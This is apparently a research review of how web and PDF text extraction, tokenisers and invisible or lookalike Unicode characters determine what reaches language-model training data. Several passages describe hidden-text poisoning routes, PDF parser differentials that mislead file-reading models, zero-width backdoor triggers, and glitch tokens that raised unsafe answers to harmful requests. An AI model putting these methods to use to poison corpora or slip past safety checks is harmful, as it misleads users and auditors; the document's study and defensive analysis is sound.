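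The table gives predictions of what each tool would do with each copy, based on the tool's documented rules and how it selects text. These predictions assume that the four paragraphs are in the middle of the article and that no later step removes repeated sentences.

| Place | Can a sighted visitor see it? | WET | Resiliparse, plain | Resiliparse, main content | Trafilatura | jusText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
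| Inline `display:none` | No | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Probably drops | Keeps |
| `hidden` attribute | Normally no | Keeps | Keeps | Probably drops | Uncertain | Keeps |
| `aria-hidden` | Yes | Keeps | Keeps | Drops | Probably drops | Keeps |
| Class hidden by a separate stylesheet | No | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| HTML comment | No | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops |
| Alt text | Normally no | Probably drops | Depends on setting | Depends on setting | Drops unless images are on | Drops |
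| Meta description | No | Drops | Drops | Drops | Drops unless metadata is on | Drops |
| JSON-LD | No | Drops | Drops | Drops | Usually drops | Drops |

A sighted visitor would see only the copy in the paragraph marked `aria-hidden`. Resiliparse's main-content mode would drop that copy and keep the one hidden by the separate stylesheet, and Trafilatura would probably do the same. So the two tools that make some effort to remove invisible text would get both paragraphs wrong, although they would do better than the others on the first row.

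WET conversion and jusText would both keep all four paragraphs, three of which are hidden. The sentence would also pass NVIDIA's test because half of its 14 words are stop words.

Resiliparse's two documentation pages give different defaults for alt text, so it is hard to predict whether the text survives. According to the manual, the tool includes alt text by default, and the manual's sample output contains an image description. The reference page lists the option as off. NVIDIA's software explicitly turns the option off, so the default doesn't affect it. A developer who relied on the default might have to check the output to know whether the corpus contained image descriptions.

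If the owner in the fourth row had called the class "hidden" instead of "note", a tool that checks class names might have dropped the paragraph without needing the stylesheet. But designers don't have to choose a name that describes what the class does, and many sites use software that generates short, meaningless names.

Position can matter as much as styling. If the owner moved all four paragraphs into the footer, a tool that removes footers would drop them, visible or not, while WET conversion would still keep them. Li and colleagues found that jusText generally removes tables completely, while resiliparse and trafilatura try to keep them, so a hidden sentence in a table cell might survive those two tools but not jusText.

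### How much the choice of extractor changes a corpus

Li and colleagues tested how much the choice of extraction tool matters by running resiliparse, trafilatura and jusText on the same pages from the WARC files behind DCLM. They then put each tool's output through the same deduplication and filters, including a quality classifier that kept the top 11 percent of documents. Of the pages that survived in at least one version, 61 percent survived in only one.

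The filters run on the text that an extractor produces, not on the original page. One extractor may return a clean article while another includes part of a menu or drops the tables, and the classifier may accept the first version and reject the second. The extractor therefore determines whether a hidden sentence stays in the document and also influences whether the document stays in the corpus.

For some sites, the choice of extractor strongly affects which pages survive. Li and colleagues looked at web domains with at least 50 surviving pages across the three versions. On 26.7 percent of these domains, one extractor accounted for at least 60 percent of the surviving pages, and on 7.6 percent it accounted for at least 80 percent. A site's page design could therefore largely determine whether its text, hidden or not, gets into a particular dataset.

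Despite these differences, models trained on the three versions scored about the same on general tests. The larger of two basic comparisons used models with seven billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and the average scores were 42.6 for resiliparse, 41.9 for trafilatura and 41.2 for jusText. The order was different at the smaller scale. When Li and colleagues repeated the smaller runs for two of the tools, the averages were 28.3 for resiliparse and 28.6 for trafilatura, a difference well within the variation between runs.

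This gives developers little reason to choose an extractor for how it treats hidden text. They have chosen extractors for their speed and for the amount of text that survives. The DCLM paper reported in 2024 that resiliparse ran about eight times as fast as trafilatura, with similar results, and that both produced better models than WET text did. NVIDIA chose jusText for Nemotron-CC because it left more text than trafilatura after a quality filter. In Li and colleagues' comparison, which used a different filter, jusText left the least text, at 124 billion tokens, compared with 135 billion for trafilatura and 193 billion for resiliparse.

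Researchers used to judge extractors by comparing their output with text that people had picked out by hand. If those people worked from the page as it appeared in a browser, this method would have penalised a tool for keeping hidden text. But Li and colleagues note that the scores don't always predict how well a model will learn from the extracted text. In one such comparison trafilatura clearly beat jusText, yet their output worked about equally well as training data. Developers have good reason to care more about how well the model performs, but a few hidden sentences among billions of documents would hardly change a general test score.

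Tables and code give developers a stronger reason to prefer one tool. Li and colleagues trained models on data of which a fifth came from pages with useful tables, then tested them on questions about tables. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9, against 3.7 for trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText. On a programming test, jusText scored up to 3.6 percentage points below the alternatives. A developer who wants good tables would therefore pick resiliparse. Whether resiliparse also removes some declared hidden text depends on its mode.

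For the mathematics dataset Nemotron-CC-Math, developers also tried extracting pages again with Lynx, a text-only browser, and used a language model to clean up the results. Lynx lays out a page but doesn't apply its stylesheets, so it would still show the museum's hidden note. Detecting that the note is hidden requires a browser that applies the site's styling.

### What happens when developers combine extractors

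Because the extractors keep such different pages, Li and colleagues suggest taking every page that survives under at least one extractor and keeping only one version of each. One variant chooses the version at random, and another prefers resiliparse's text, then trafilatura's, then jusText's.

With the same filter threshold for each tool and this order of preference, the combined corpus had 283 billion tokens, 47 percent more than resiliparse's 193 billion. At a larger scale, Li and colleagues kept the top 15 percent of documents for trafilatura and jusText and the top 11 percent for resiliparse. This produced 662 billion tokens, 71 percent more than the 386 billion from resiliparse alone, with about the same scores on general tests. Some of the extra text was near-copies, because deduplicating each version separately can leave different copies of the same document in each. After another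 round of deduplication, the gain was up to 58 percent.

The extra text is useful. Li and colleagues also tried loosening the quality filter on the output of a single extractor, resiliparse. This gave them 650 billion tokens, nearly as many as the combined corpus, but the model trained on them scored 47.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while models trained on combined corpora of similar size scored about 51. Combining extractors helped more when the researchers began with less raw data, because the extra text meant the model repeated fewer documents during training. Developers therefore have more reason to combine tools as they run short of new web text.

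Li and colleagues measured yield and performance, so the effect on hidden text has to be inferred. All three extractors would keep a sentence that a separate stylesheet hides in the middle of an article. The sentence would then enter the corpus if any of the three versions of the page passed the filters, which makes its inclusion more likely than if a developer had used only one extractor. If the added pages contain such sentences as often as the others do, the number of planted sentences in the corpus grows roughly in proportion to the number of pages, while their share of the text stays about the same.

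The effect is different for a sentence hidden by an inline `display:none`. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 pages containing such a sentence pass the filters in jusText's version. A corpus built with jusText alone would have 100 copies, while one built with resiliparse's main-content mode alone would have none, because resiliparse drops the sentence. Now suppose that trafilatura drops it too, and that 40 of the 100 pages also pass the filters in resiliparse's or trafilatura's version. The order of preference would replace jusText's text on those 40 pages with a version that lacks the sentence, leaving 60 copies. Combining the tools would let in less of this text than using jusText alone, but more than using resiliparse alone.

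Choosing versions at random would leave between 60 and 100 copies, since jusText's version would sometimes be chosen on the 40 shared pages. Letting more of jusText's documents through the filter, as Li and colleagues did to reach their largest gain, would probably add more. A developer could remove most of these copies by deleting elements with an inline `display:none` before running the extractors, but the museum's note would remain because its tag doesn't indicate that it is hidden.

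## What text do the extraction tools themselves create?

Extraction artefacts are strings that software creates by accident. Most are unremarkable, such as a menu item stuck to the end of a sentence, but models have learned a few of them. The best-documented case is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy".

### A phrase from two columns

The phrase is nonsense. Scientists use *scanning* electron microscopes, while "vegetative" describes growing plants or bacteria. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a Russian chemist first noticed the phrase in a paper on wastewater and commented on it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a forum for criticism of published research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then searched for the phrase and found more examples, mostly in papers by authors in Iran.

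Magazinov guessed that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article with two columns. The left column mentions a "vegetative cell wall" directly opposite the words "electron microscopy" in the right column. Software that reads straight across the gap joins "vegetative" to "electron microscopy". Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, attribute the phrase to scans of two 1950s articles in *Bacteriological Reviews*.

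The phrase may also have a second, unrelated origin. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and Retraction Watch reported in a follow-up that a typo might explain the phrase better than AI does. The dates support this, because Snoswell and colleagues found the phrase in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, before language models were in wide use. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, did not produce the phrase when they tested it. So the phrase probably came from scans in the digitised text and from a translation slip in the Iranian papers. The evidence for the slip is circumstantial, though, and the wastewater paper's corresponding author did not answer Retraction Watch's questions.

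By April 2025 the phrase was in 22 papers. Springer Nature had retracted the wastewater paper, citing several problems. Elsevier at first defended the wording in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction. Once journals had published the phrase, it was ordinary visible text, so a filter for hidden content would not have removed it.

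Snoswell and colleagues tested whether models had learned the erroneous phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by having them continue snippets of the original papers. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still reproduced the error. In one test of a GPT-3.5 model, completions with the phrase were 2.2 times as likely as the next alternative.

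Snoswell and colleagues compared what is known about each model's training data and concluded that Common Crawl was the most likely source. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. GPT-3 was much larger than GPT-2 and was trained on far more text, so it would probably memorize more rare phrases whatever their source. The comparison also doesn't show whether the models got the phrase from the old scans or the later papers. Removing the phrase with a keyword filter would delete articles that explain the mistake as well.

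### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

Artefacts can also end up in a tokeniser's vocabulary. Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which developers run on a sample of text before training the model. The algorithm starts with single bytes or characters, merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. A string that is common in the sample may therefore get its own token, even if it is junk.

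The model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers that training adjusts. If a token is common in the tokeniser's sample but nearly absent from the model's training text, its embedding will hold almost no useful information. Such under-trained tokens are one source of "glitch tokens", which can make a model misread, garble or invent text. The best-known glitch token is SolidGoldMagikarp, a username.

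Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find under-trained tokens from the model's own numbers. In many models, training includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks embeddings that the training text doesn't use. An input embedding with a length close to zero is therefore suspicious. Some models use the same embeddings for input and output, and for these the researchers average the embeddings of tokens known to be unused. If *u* is that average and *e* is the embedding of another token, the distance between them is

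1 − (*e* · *u*) / (‖*e*‖ ‖*u*‖).

The result is zero when the two point in the same direction, so a small value suggests the token is also unused. The researchers then test the most suspicious 2 percent of tokens with repetitive prompts that would lead the model to output a normal token. They count a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1 percent on every prompt.

They checked the method on OLMo, a model whose training data is public. The embedding measures closely tracked how often each token occurred in that data. Testing all 49,575 eligible tokens confirmed 191 as under-trained. Testing only the most suspicious 2 percent confirmed 175, so the shortcut missed few of the under-trained tokens.

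Across the models Land and Bartolo studied, under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1 to 1 percent of the vocabulary. A mismatch between tokeniser and training data seems to increase their number a lot. GPT-NeoX's developers used The Pile both to build the tokeniser and to train the model, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens in that model. OLMo's developers reused the tokeniser with different training data, and their model had more than 17 times as many.

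Some of these tokens preserve traces of faulty software:

- The tokeniser of the Yi model has tokens such as "nConsequently" and "nInterestingly". Programmers write a line break as a backslash followed by "n", so a program that lost the backslash may have left the "n" attached to the next word.
- The tokeniser of Cohere's Command R models has tokens for an English flag followed by invisible characters. Land and Bartolo traced these to an open-source tool for reading Wikipedia, which had converted pictures of flags into emoji. Its maintainers have released a fix.
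- Mistral's tokeniser has many punctuation sequences that end in a carriage return, an invisible code that some systems put at the end of a line. If developers strip that code from the training text but not from the tokeniser's sample, the tokens remain and the model never learns them.

Only the flag has a confirmed cause. Land and Bartolo offer the line-break explanation as a possibility, and the carriage-return explanation is an inference from their advice to process text the same way at every stage.

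One document can be enough to create a token. The tokeniser data for StarCoder2, a model for programming, is public, and Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens to a single file that demonstrated very long variable names in Java. Others came from a list of solutions to a word game. These look like accidents. Someone could try to create a token deliberately by getting a repetitive file into a tokeniser's sample, but this is conjecture. The token would do little unless it later appeared in a prompt.

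### Glitch tokens in 2026

Newer models still have the problem, though recent counts use a broader definition. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to repeat, spell and count the characters of every token in their vocabularies. Between 11.9 and 19.5 percent of tokens failed at least one test. The spelling and counting tests date back to *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li et al., 2024), which analysed 7,895 glitch tokens.

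Tang and colleagues' tests are looser than the earlier one, so their results don't show that under-training has become twenty times as common since 2024. About a fifth of the failing tokens failed only the letter-counting test, and models are often bad at counting letters. On repetition alone, the failure rate is still 7 to 10 percent, but that test counts any inexact copy as a failure, which may include a copy that only lacks a leading space. Most of the gap between the 11,733 tokens it flagged in Llama 3.1 8B and the 556 under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the closely related Llama 3 8B probably comes from the difference in tests.

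Tang and colleagues also found that the way a string is split into tokens causes many of the failures. One model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but when the same name was given as the single token "fortawesome", it described a game about building forts. GlitchPatch replaces the faulty token with ordinary tokens that spell the same string. This fixed an average of 85 percent of the glitch tokens.

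Deleting faulty tokens from the tokeniser works less well, because the algorithm may need them to build longer tokens. In Qwen3.8-27B, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokeniser also uses it to build "Infrastructure", which works normally. Removing the rules that form glitch tokens fixed 41 percent of those tokens, but it broke so many normal ones that the overall failure rate rose from 11.9 to 12.7 percent.

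Glitch tokens can affect safety as well as spelling. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers 23.4 percent of the time, compared with 6.1 percent when they split the same text into ordinary tokens.

Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* as a recent case of a glitch token, but that post describes Claude responding oddly to a message that referred to text "below" and contained none. Its writer thought the model was filling in the missing part of the prompt, an explanation that doesn't involve a badly trained token.

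### The two texts of a PDF

The text stored in a PDF can differ from the text visible on the page. *Information Extraction from Visually Rich Documents with Font Style Embeddings* (2021) distinguishes native PDFs, which software creates with the text inside them, from scanned PDFs, which contain only images. Libraries and publishers often use optical character recognition (OCR) software to read the letters in their scans, then store the result in the file as a text layer. Readers see the scan, while search tools and extractors use the text layer, including any errors in it.

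Text extracted from native PDFs can also differ from what appears on the printed page. HTML normally stores a paragraph as continuous text, but a PDF stores commands that draw characters at particular positions. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* (2025) explains that a program can write those commands in any order without changing how the page looks, but that many extraction tools follow the order in the file. Columns often cause problems because the commands don't have to mark where one ends and the next begins.

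A developer can extract the stored text or ignore it and run OCR on an image of each page. From the way the two methods work, they should give different results in cases like these:

| In the PDF | Text-layer extraction | OCR |
|---|---|---|
| White words on a white page | Keeps them | Misses them |
| Words inside a photograph | Misses them | Usually reads them |
| A font that draws a different letter from the stored one | Returns the stored letter | Returns the drawn letter |
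| Characters stored in scrambled order | May return scrambled text | Follows the page layout |
| A scan with a faulty text layer | Repeats the old errors | Reads the page afresh and may make new errors |

OCR output is closer to what a person sees, but *AdaParse* (2025) notes that OCR often runs orders of magnitude slower than text extraction, a significant drawback when processing millions of files.

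*CCpdf* (2023) built a corpus from PDFs in Common Crawl. Its software predicted whether each file needed OCR, then sent it to either an OCR program or a faster extraction tool. This saves a lot of computing, but it only checks that a file has usable text, so it can miss text that doesn't match the page. If a PDF's stored text is clean but differs from what the page shows, the file would probably go to the faster tool, which would return the stored text.

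OCR also introduced errors. Setting the expected language in advance made the OCR program faster but less accurate, because the setting was sometimes wrong. The builders suggested discarding documents when a language detector identified a different language from the one set. That would catch a Polish page read as English, but not two English columns read straight across as one, because the detector would still classify the text as English.

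### When two programs read one file differently

Security researchers call this kind of disagreement, in which two programs extract different content from the same file, a parser differential. It becomes a weakness when one program checks the file and the other acts on it. Attackers have long exploited such differences between web servers, and *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a person who looks at the page and a model that receives the extracted text.

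Researchers have shown that someone can deliberately make the extracted text differ from what readers see. PDF Mirage, an attack older than today's language models, changed a PDF's fonts so that online services extracted different content from what people saw. *Complete Evasion, Zero Modification* scrambled the character order of a machine-written document without changing how the page looked, and a detector of AI-written text classified it as human-written. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) points out that an attack like this doesn't need a hidden message, because rearranging visible text can change its meaning.

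Office files can also store text differently from how they display it, as when a spreadsheet cell stores a value in one form and shows it in another. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* found that its test documents passed file-upload checks because they were valid files with no malware. It also cites earlier research on PDFs in which the software that read the file mattered more than the choice of model. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) argues that the extracted text may matter more for security than the page the user sees, because it determines what enters a search assistant's prompt.

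In these demonstrations, a service reads the files while someone is using it. The same PDFs could plausibly carry hidden text into a pretraining corpus if the developer extracts the stored text, as CCpdf did for many files, but the demonstrations don't establish that anyone has poisoned a model this way. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the models could have learned it from papers that printed it visibly.

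The difference also complicates later investigations, because an auditor who opens a suspicious PDF, or extracts it again with another tool, may get different text from the version in the corpus. The auditor needs the developer's extracted copy to know what text the model was trained on.

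## Do invisible and lookalike characters survive cleaning, and do models learn them?

Invisible and lookalike characters mostly survive the cleaning steps that developers have published, and models can learn them. The strongest evidence of learning comes from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small, specialised set of documents. The evidence on pretraining is older, mostly concerns visible strings, and suggests that a string usually has to occur many times before it has a measurable effect on a model.

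### What the characters are for

Unicode includes characters that draw nothing because some writing systems and emoji need them.

| Class | Ordinary use |
|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | Marking where a line may break in scripts without spaces, such as Thai; keeping letters apart in Persian; joining several emoji into one |
| Tag characters | Spelling out the region code inside the flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
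| Variation selectors | Choosing between two forms of the character before them, such as a plain or a coloured heart |
| Direction controls | Putting words in the right order when Arabic or Hebrew is mixed with English |
| Lookalike characters | Writing other languages, such as Russian or Greek |

The tag characters include an invisible counterpart for every printable character on an English keyboard, so someone could write a whole English sentence in them. Aiersilan, Yousefi and Pless (2026) note in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* that virtually no font displays these characters.

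Some invisible characters change how the text around them looks. For example, the zero-width non-joiner separates two characters that would otherwise merge into one shape, as *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) explains. Deleting it everywhere would leave many Persian words misspelled.

Whether a character is invisible or looks like another also depends on the font. Most programs draw a box or a question mark for a character the font lacks, so a rare character meant to be invisible may show up on some devices.

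### Where the idea came from

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) began the systematic study of these characters as a weakness in language software with *Bad Characters*. They altered sentences in four ways that left the displayed text the same: inserting invisible characters, swapping letters for lookalikes, using direction controls to store letters in a different order from the one displayed, and adding characters followed by backspaces that erase them on screen.

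For each sentence, a program tried many positions for these changes and kept the most damaging ones. Boucher and colleagues tested eight systems this way, including Google's and Microsoft's commercial translation services. A single change could substantially reduce a vulnerable model's performance, and three made most models useless.

Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, which detected toxicity, emotion, or the names of people and places. Boucher and colleagues suspected that these models' tokenisers discarded the characters or that the training data contained them. Lookalike characters did work on the same models, so the two kinds of character need separate tests.

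The experiments altered the input to models that had already been trained. Boucher and colleagues listed invisibly poisoning training sets as another possible use, and others had already begun to explore it. *BadNL* (2020) listed zero-width characters among those that could serve as hidden backdoor triggers. *Boosting Big Brother*, a later study by Boucher, Pajola and colleagues, found that the same kinds of change could manipulate Google and Bing results.

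### How one letter changes a word's tokens

The tokeniser of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a single token for the word "dream" with the space before it. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024), in *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks*, show what happens when someone replaces the Latin a with a Cyrillic а:

| Word as displayed | Token numbers with Latin a | Token numbers with Cyrillic а |
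|---|---|---|
| dream | 4320 | 288, 260, 16142, 76 |
| a | 257 | 12466, 108 |

The four tokens for "dream" are "d" with its leading space, "re", the Cyrillic letter, and "m". Hardly anyone writes "dream" with a Cyrillic letter, so byte-pair encoding never joined these pieces into a longer token. The letter on its own becomes two tokens because computers store Cyrillic а as two bytes, and GPT-2 has no token that combines both with a leading space.

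An invisible character in the middle of a word has a similar effect. It stops the tokeniser from joining the letters on either side, and it adds tokens of its own. A zero-width space is three bytes long and a tag character is four, so a tokeniser without a dedicated token for them may need three or four tokens to encode each one.

None of the four tokens is 4320, the usual token for "dream". What a model has learned about that token therefore doesn't automatically apply to the altered word, although the model may work out the connection from the surrounding text. The odd sequence is also very rare elsewhere, which makes it useful for checking later whether a model trained on a particular document.

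### What normalisation changes and what it leaves

Unicode often allows the same text to be stored in more than one way. For example, the letter é can be one character, or an e followed by a separate accent. Normalisation converts such variants to a single form, so a search for "café" finds both versions. The Unicode standard defines four normalisation forms, based on two kinds of equivalence.

Canonical equivalence covers different encodings of the same character, such as the two versions of é. Compatibility equivalence is looser, and treats a superscript ² as a 2 and the wide Latin letters used in East Asian text as ordinary ones. The normalization forms NFC and NFD apply only canonical equivalence, while NFKC and NFKD apply both. The forms ending in C combine letters and accents where possible, and those ending in D separate them.

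None of the four merges Cyrillic а with Latin a. The two letters look alike but belong to different alphabets, and merging them would damage ordinary text. For example, the Cyrillic capital В looks like a Latin B, but its lower-case form is в. If software replaced it with the Latin letter, converting a Russian word to lower case would misspell it.

Normalisation also leaves zero-width characters, tag characters and variation selectors in place. A related Unicode operation for comparing names deletes many of them, but it also lowercases every letter, so it would be a poor way to clean training text.

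The Unicode Consortium publishes a separate table of lookalike characters. According to paultendo's post *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the table has about 6,565 entries and is meant for detecting lookalikes, not replacing them. The table and NFKC disagree, for example, on the old "long s" (ſ), which looks like an f but which NFKC correctly turns into an s.

Normalisation can even make a hidden change visible. Wei and colleagues used 28 lookalike substitutions, two of which replace c and C with an old form of the Greek letter sigma. NFKC converts these into the usual sigmas, ς and Σ, which no reader would mistake for a c. It would leave nearly all of the other 26 unchanged.

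### From the website to the tokeniser

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2026) has the most complete test of survival. The technique is meant to let writers mark their documents invisibly and later check whether someone has fine-tuned a model on them. This only works if the marks survive ordinary processing.

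The researchers displayed each of the 235 characters that Unicode classes as control or format characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet. They discarded those that left a visible mark or disturbed the layout, which left 130. Tag characters account for 97 of the original 235, so they probably make up most of the 130. Variation selectors belong to a different Unicode category, so the test didn't cover them.

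| Stage | Characters that survived, out of 130 |
|---|---:|
| LinkedIn, Reddit, Wikipedia and GitHub | 130 on each |
| PDF, text extracted by a program | 20 or 2, depending on the font |
| Reconstructed C4, CCNet, RedPajama, Dolma and FineWeb pipelines | 130 in each |
| Reconstructed pipeline of The Pile | 123 |
| T5-small's tokeniser | 124 |
| Nine other tokenisers | 130 in each |

Li, Eichler and colleagues put the characters in posts, articles or documents on the four websites, then recovered them by copying the displayed text and by reading the page source. In the source, Reddit had converted all 130 characters to escape codes, which spell out a character's number in ordinary text, and LinkedIn had converted 105. An extractor would have to decode these codes to recover the characters. Most extractors decode standard HTML escape codes, but they skip scripts, so they wouldn't decode text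 that a site stores inside one.

PDFs were much less reliable. With the font DejaVu Sans, 20 characters survived extraction, but only two did with Helvetica. When text was copied by hand, the number that survived ranged from none in Firefox to 20 in two other viewers. An author who relied on invisible marks in a PDF would have to choose the font and characters carefully, and couldn't control which program a developer used to read the file.

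To test the cleaning pipelines, the researchers used the dataset builders' published code where they could and rewrote any missing parts based on the papers. They put each of the 130 characters into a sample sentence and ran it through each pipeline. The Pile's pipeline removed seven characters: six obsolete formatting codes and the byte order mark, which programs often leave at the start of a file. These removals look like routine tidying of damaged files, not a defence against hidden text.

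The samples came from collections of plain text, so the test probably skipped the conversion from HTML. An extractor that drops unprintable characters during that conversion would remove them before cleaning begins. The results are weak evidence of how commercial developers clean their data, which they don't disclose.

Some of the public pipelines gave text with invisible characters a lower quality score, so a quality filter may drop the whole document even when cleaning leaves the characters in. A marked document may therefore be less likely to be included than the table suggests. Li, Eichler and colleagues regard this as harmless, since an author who marks a text to catch unauthorised use is happy for a developer to leave it out, but for someone trying to poison a corpus, exclusion would be a failure.

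T5-small's tokeniser ignored six of the 130 characters. The other nine tokenisers, including those of GPT-4o, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-R1, represented all of them. *Out of Sight* (2026) describes the same behaviour in modern tokenisers generally.

However, a tokeniser can represent a character without distinguishing it from others. In T5-small, each of the 124 remaining characters added exactly one token. T5's tokeniser can't split an unfamiliar character into bytes, so most of them probably became the same "unknown" token. If so, a T5 model could learn that an unusual character was present, but not which one.

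The T5 tokenisers also distort a comparison with emoji. Li, Eichler and colleagues found that about 22 percent of invisible characters added just one token, but nearly all of that share comes from two T5 models. The figure for emoji was 21 percent, so they concluded that tokenisers handle both equally well. In the other eight tokenisers, only about 4 percent of invisible characters add just one token, and most need three or four. This makes marked text longer, and may also make the marks easier to learn. Wei and colleagues found that, in small models, strings made of rarer tokens left a stronger trace.

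### Learning an invisible mark in fine-tuning

Li, Eichler and colleagues built their marks from 121 of the characters, leaving out nine direction controls. Single characters had worked poorly in early trials, so they used groups of four. Each mark has eight groups. The first five are the "cue" and the last three are the "reply". They put most of the cue in one section of a document and the reply in the next, and repeated the groups between the visible words.

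After fine-tuning, the model was prompted with a passage containing the cue, and its output was searched for the invisible reply. A model that had never trained on the mark would have almost no chance of producing the right 12 characters.

To rule out luck more formally, an author receives a set of *K* marks, uses one at random and keeps the rest unused. The auditor tests the model with all of them and ranks them by how often the reply appears. If the model never trained on the documents, the chosen mark is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so its chance of finishing in the top *k* places is at most

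*k* / *K*.

With 100 marks and a rule that only first place counts, the false positive rate is therefore at most 1 percent.

The main experiments used LLaMA-2 7B and Mistral 7B, two older open models with seven billion parameters each, and three collections of text: blog posts, poems and news articles. In each case, the researchers fine-tuned on 1,000 documents, of which 40 (4 percent) carried the mark, except that Mistral needed 60 marked documents for the blog posts. They trained only a small set of added parameters, using a common method called LoRA that takes relatively little compute, and went through the documents three times.

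They detected the mark in 29 of 30 tests (96.7 percent), which covered two models, three collections and five marks. With so few tests, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 83 to nearly 100 percent. The absence of false positives is better established, because no unused mark produced its reply in more than 100,000 attempts.

The one failure was in Mistral trained on news articles, where one of the five marks never produced a reply. This casts doubt on another of the study's calculations. If each prompt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* prompts all fail is

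(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For Mistral and the news articles, *p* was about 0.3, so the chance of missing a mark completely should have been around 10⁻²⁵, but one mark in five failed completely. Some marks are evidently much harder for a model to learn than others, and more prompts won't reveal a mark it never learned.

With ten or so marked blog posts or poems, the models almost never produced the reply. Above a threshold number of marked documents, the rate rose steeply and then levelled off at between 75 and 98 percent. The threshold for blog posts was about 40 documents for LLaMA and about 60 for Mistral. Adding unmarked documents had no consistent effect, even when the marked ones fell to 0.25 percent of the total. With 3,000 news articles, Mistral produced the reply 74 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for both 1,000 and 9,000. The researchers attribute these swings to the small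 datasets.

The models were also exposed to the mark more often than the figure of forty documents suggests. The researchers estimate that part of the mark occurs about once every 32 words, or roughly ten times in a poem and 46 times in a news article. Forty documents therefore contain about 400 to 1,800 repetitions, and training covered them three times.

A larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, appears only in a test of many marks at once. The test used up to 50 marks, with 100 documents for each. The set for the smaller models held 5,000 documents, so if the larger model's set was the same size, every document carried a mark when all 50 were used. Models produced the right reply more often as the number of marks increased, possibly because training on so much text with invisible characters makes a model more likely to produce them in general.

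All these results come from fine-tuning models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. Li, Eichler and colleagues make no claim about pretraining, where a few dozen documents would be a tiny part of the text. They say that even some ways of fine-tuning a whole model might weaken the signal. They also found that paraphrasing a document with another model, or translating it into another language and back, removed every mark. A developer who rewrites web pages this way before training would therefore remove the marks without looking for them. Developers can also search for the characters and strip them out.

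### Marks in pretraining data

Two studies from early 2024 tested marks in pretraining. Both measured a model's loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to each token that actually comes next. For a string of *n* tokens, it is

loss = −(1/*n*) Σ log *p*(*t*ᵢ),

where *p*(*t*ᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to token *i* after the ones before it. Training on a string lowers the loss on it. This makes for a more sensitive test than waiting for the model to reproduce the string, but the auditor needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

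Wei and colleagues tested two kinds of mark, which they called data watermarks. One was a random string, which an owner could hide on the page, added to the end of each document. The other replaced letters with lookalikes, choosing the substitutions at random for each word. They compared the model's loss on the mark they had used with its average loss on many random marks they hadn't, and expressed the difference in standard deviations, as a Z-score. A score below −2 would occur by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

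In models with 70 million parameters, trained on 100 million tokens, the signal from random strings grew stronger as more documents were marked, but improved little beyond 200. Lookalike characters were generally weaker than random strings in these tests, though with 256 marked documents they worked about as well as a random string of 20 characters. The marks were weaker with more training data and stronger in a larger model.

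Lookalikes also interfere with each other when several owners use them, which random strings hardly do. Each word has only a few swappable letters, so different owners soon produce the same spellings, and a model trained on all of them no longer favours any one owner's version. When Li, Eichler and colleagues tested the method with 50 owners' marks in a fine-tuning set, the Z-scores were between about −0.1 and −0.6, too weak to detect anything.

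Wei and colleagues studied BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. Its training data happened to include hashes, long strings of seemingly random digits and letters that programmers use to identify files. The researchers could reliably detect hashes that occurred at least 90 times. Some of the longest, with 128 characters, were detectable after only 12 occurrences, while those with 32 characters needed more than 100. In a version of BLOOM with seven billion parameters, only the most frequent hashes were detectable. The hashes were all visible text, so the figure of 90 may not hold for lookalikes or invisible characters.

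Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) reported a less encouraging result for owners in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. Mapmakers used to include streets that don't exist to recognise copies of their maps, and the researchers tried the same with text. They inserted made-up sequences into 7,500 public-domain books, one sequence per book, and the books became part of the training data for CroissantLLM, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on three trillion tokens.

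They measured detection by AUC, the chance that a test scores a randomly chosen trap from the training data above a similar sequence that wasn't in it. Guessing gives 0.5. The figures below are for their best test, which divides the model's loss by another model's because some sequences are easier to predict than others.

| Length of trap | 10 repetitions | 100 repetitions | 1,000 repetitions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
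| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

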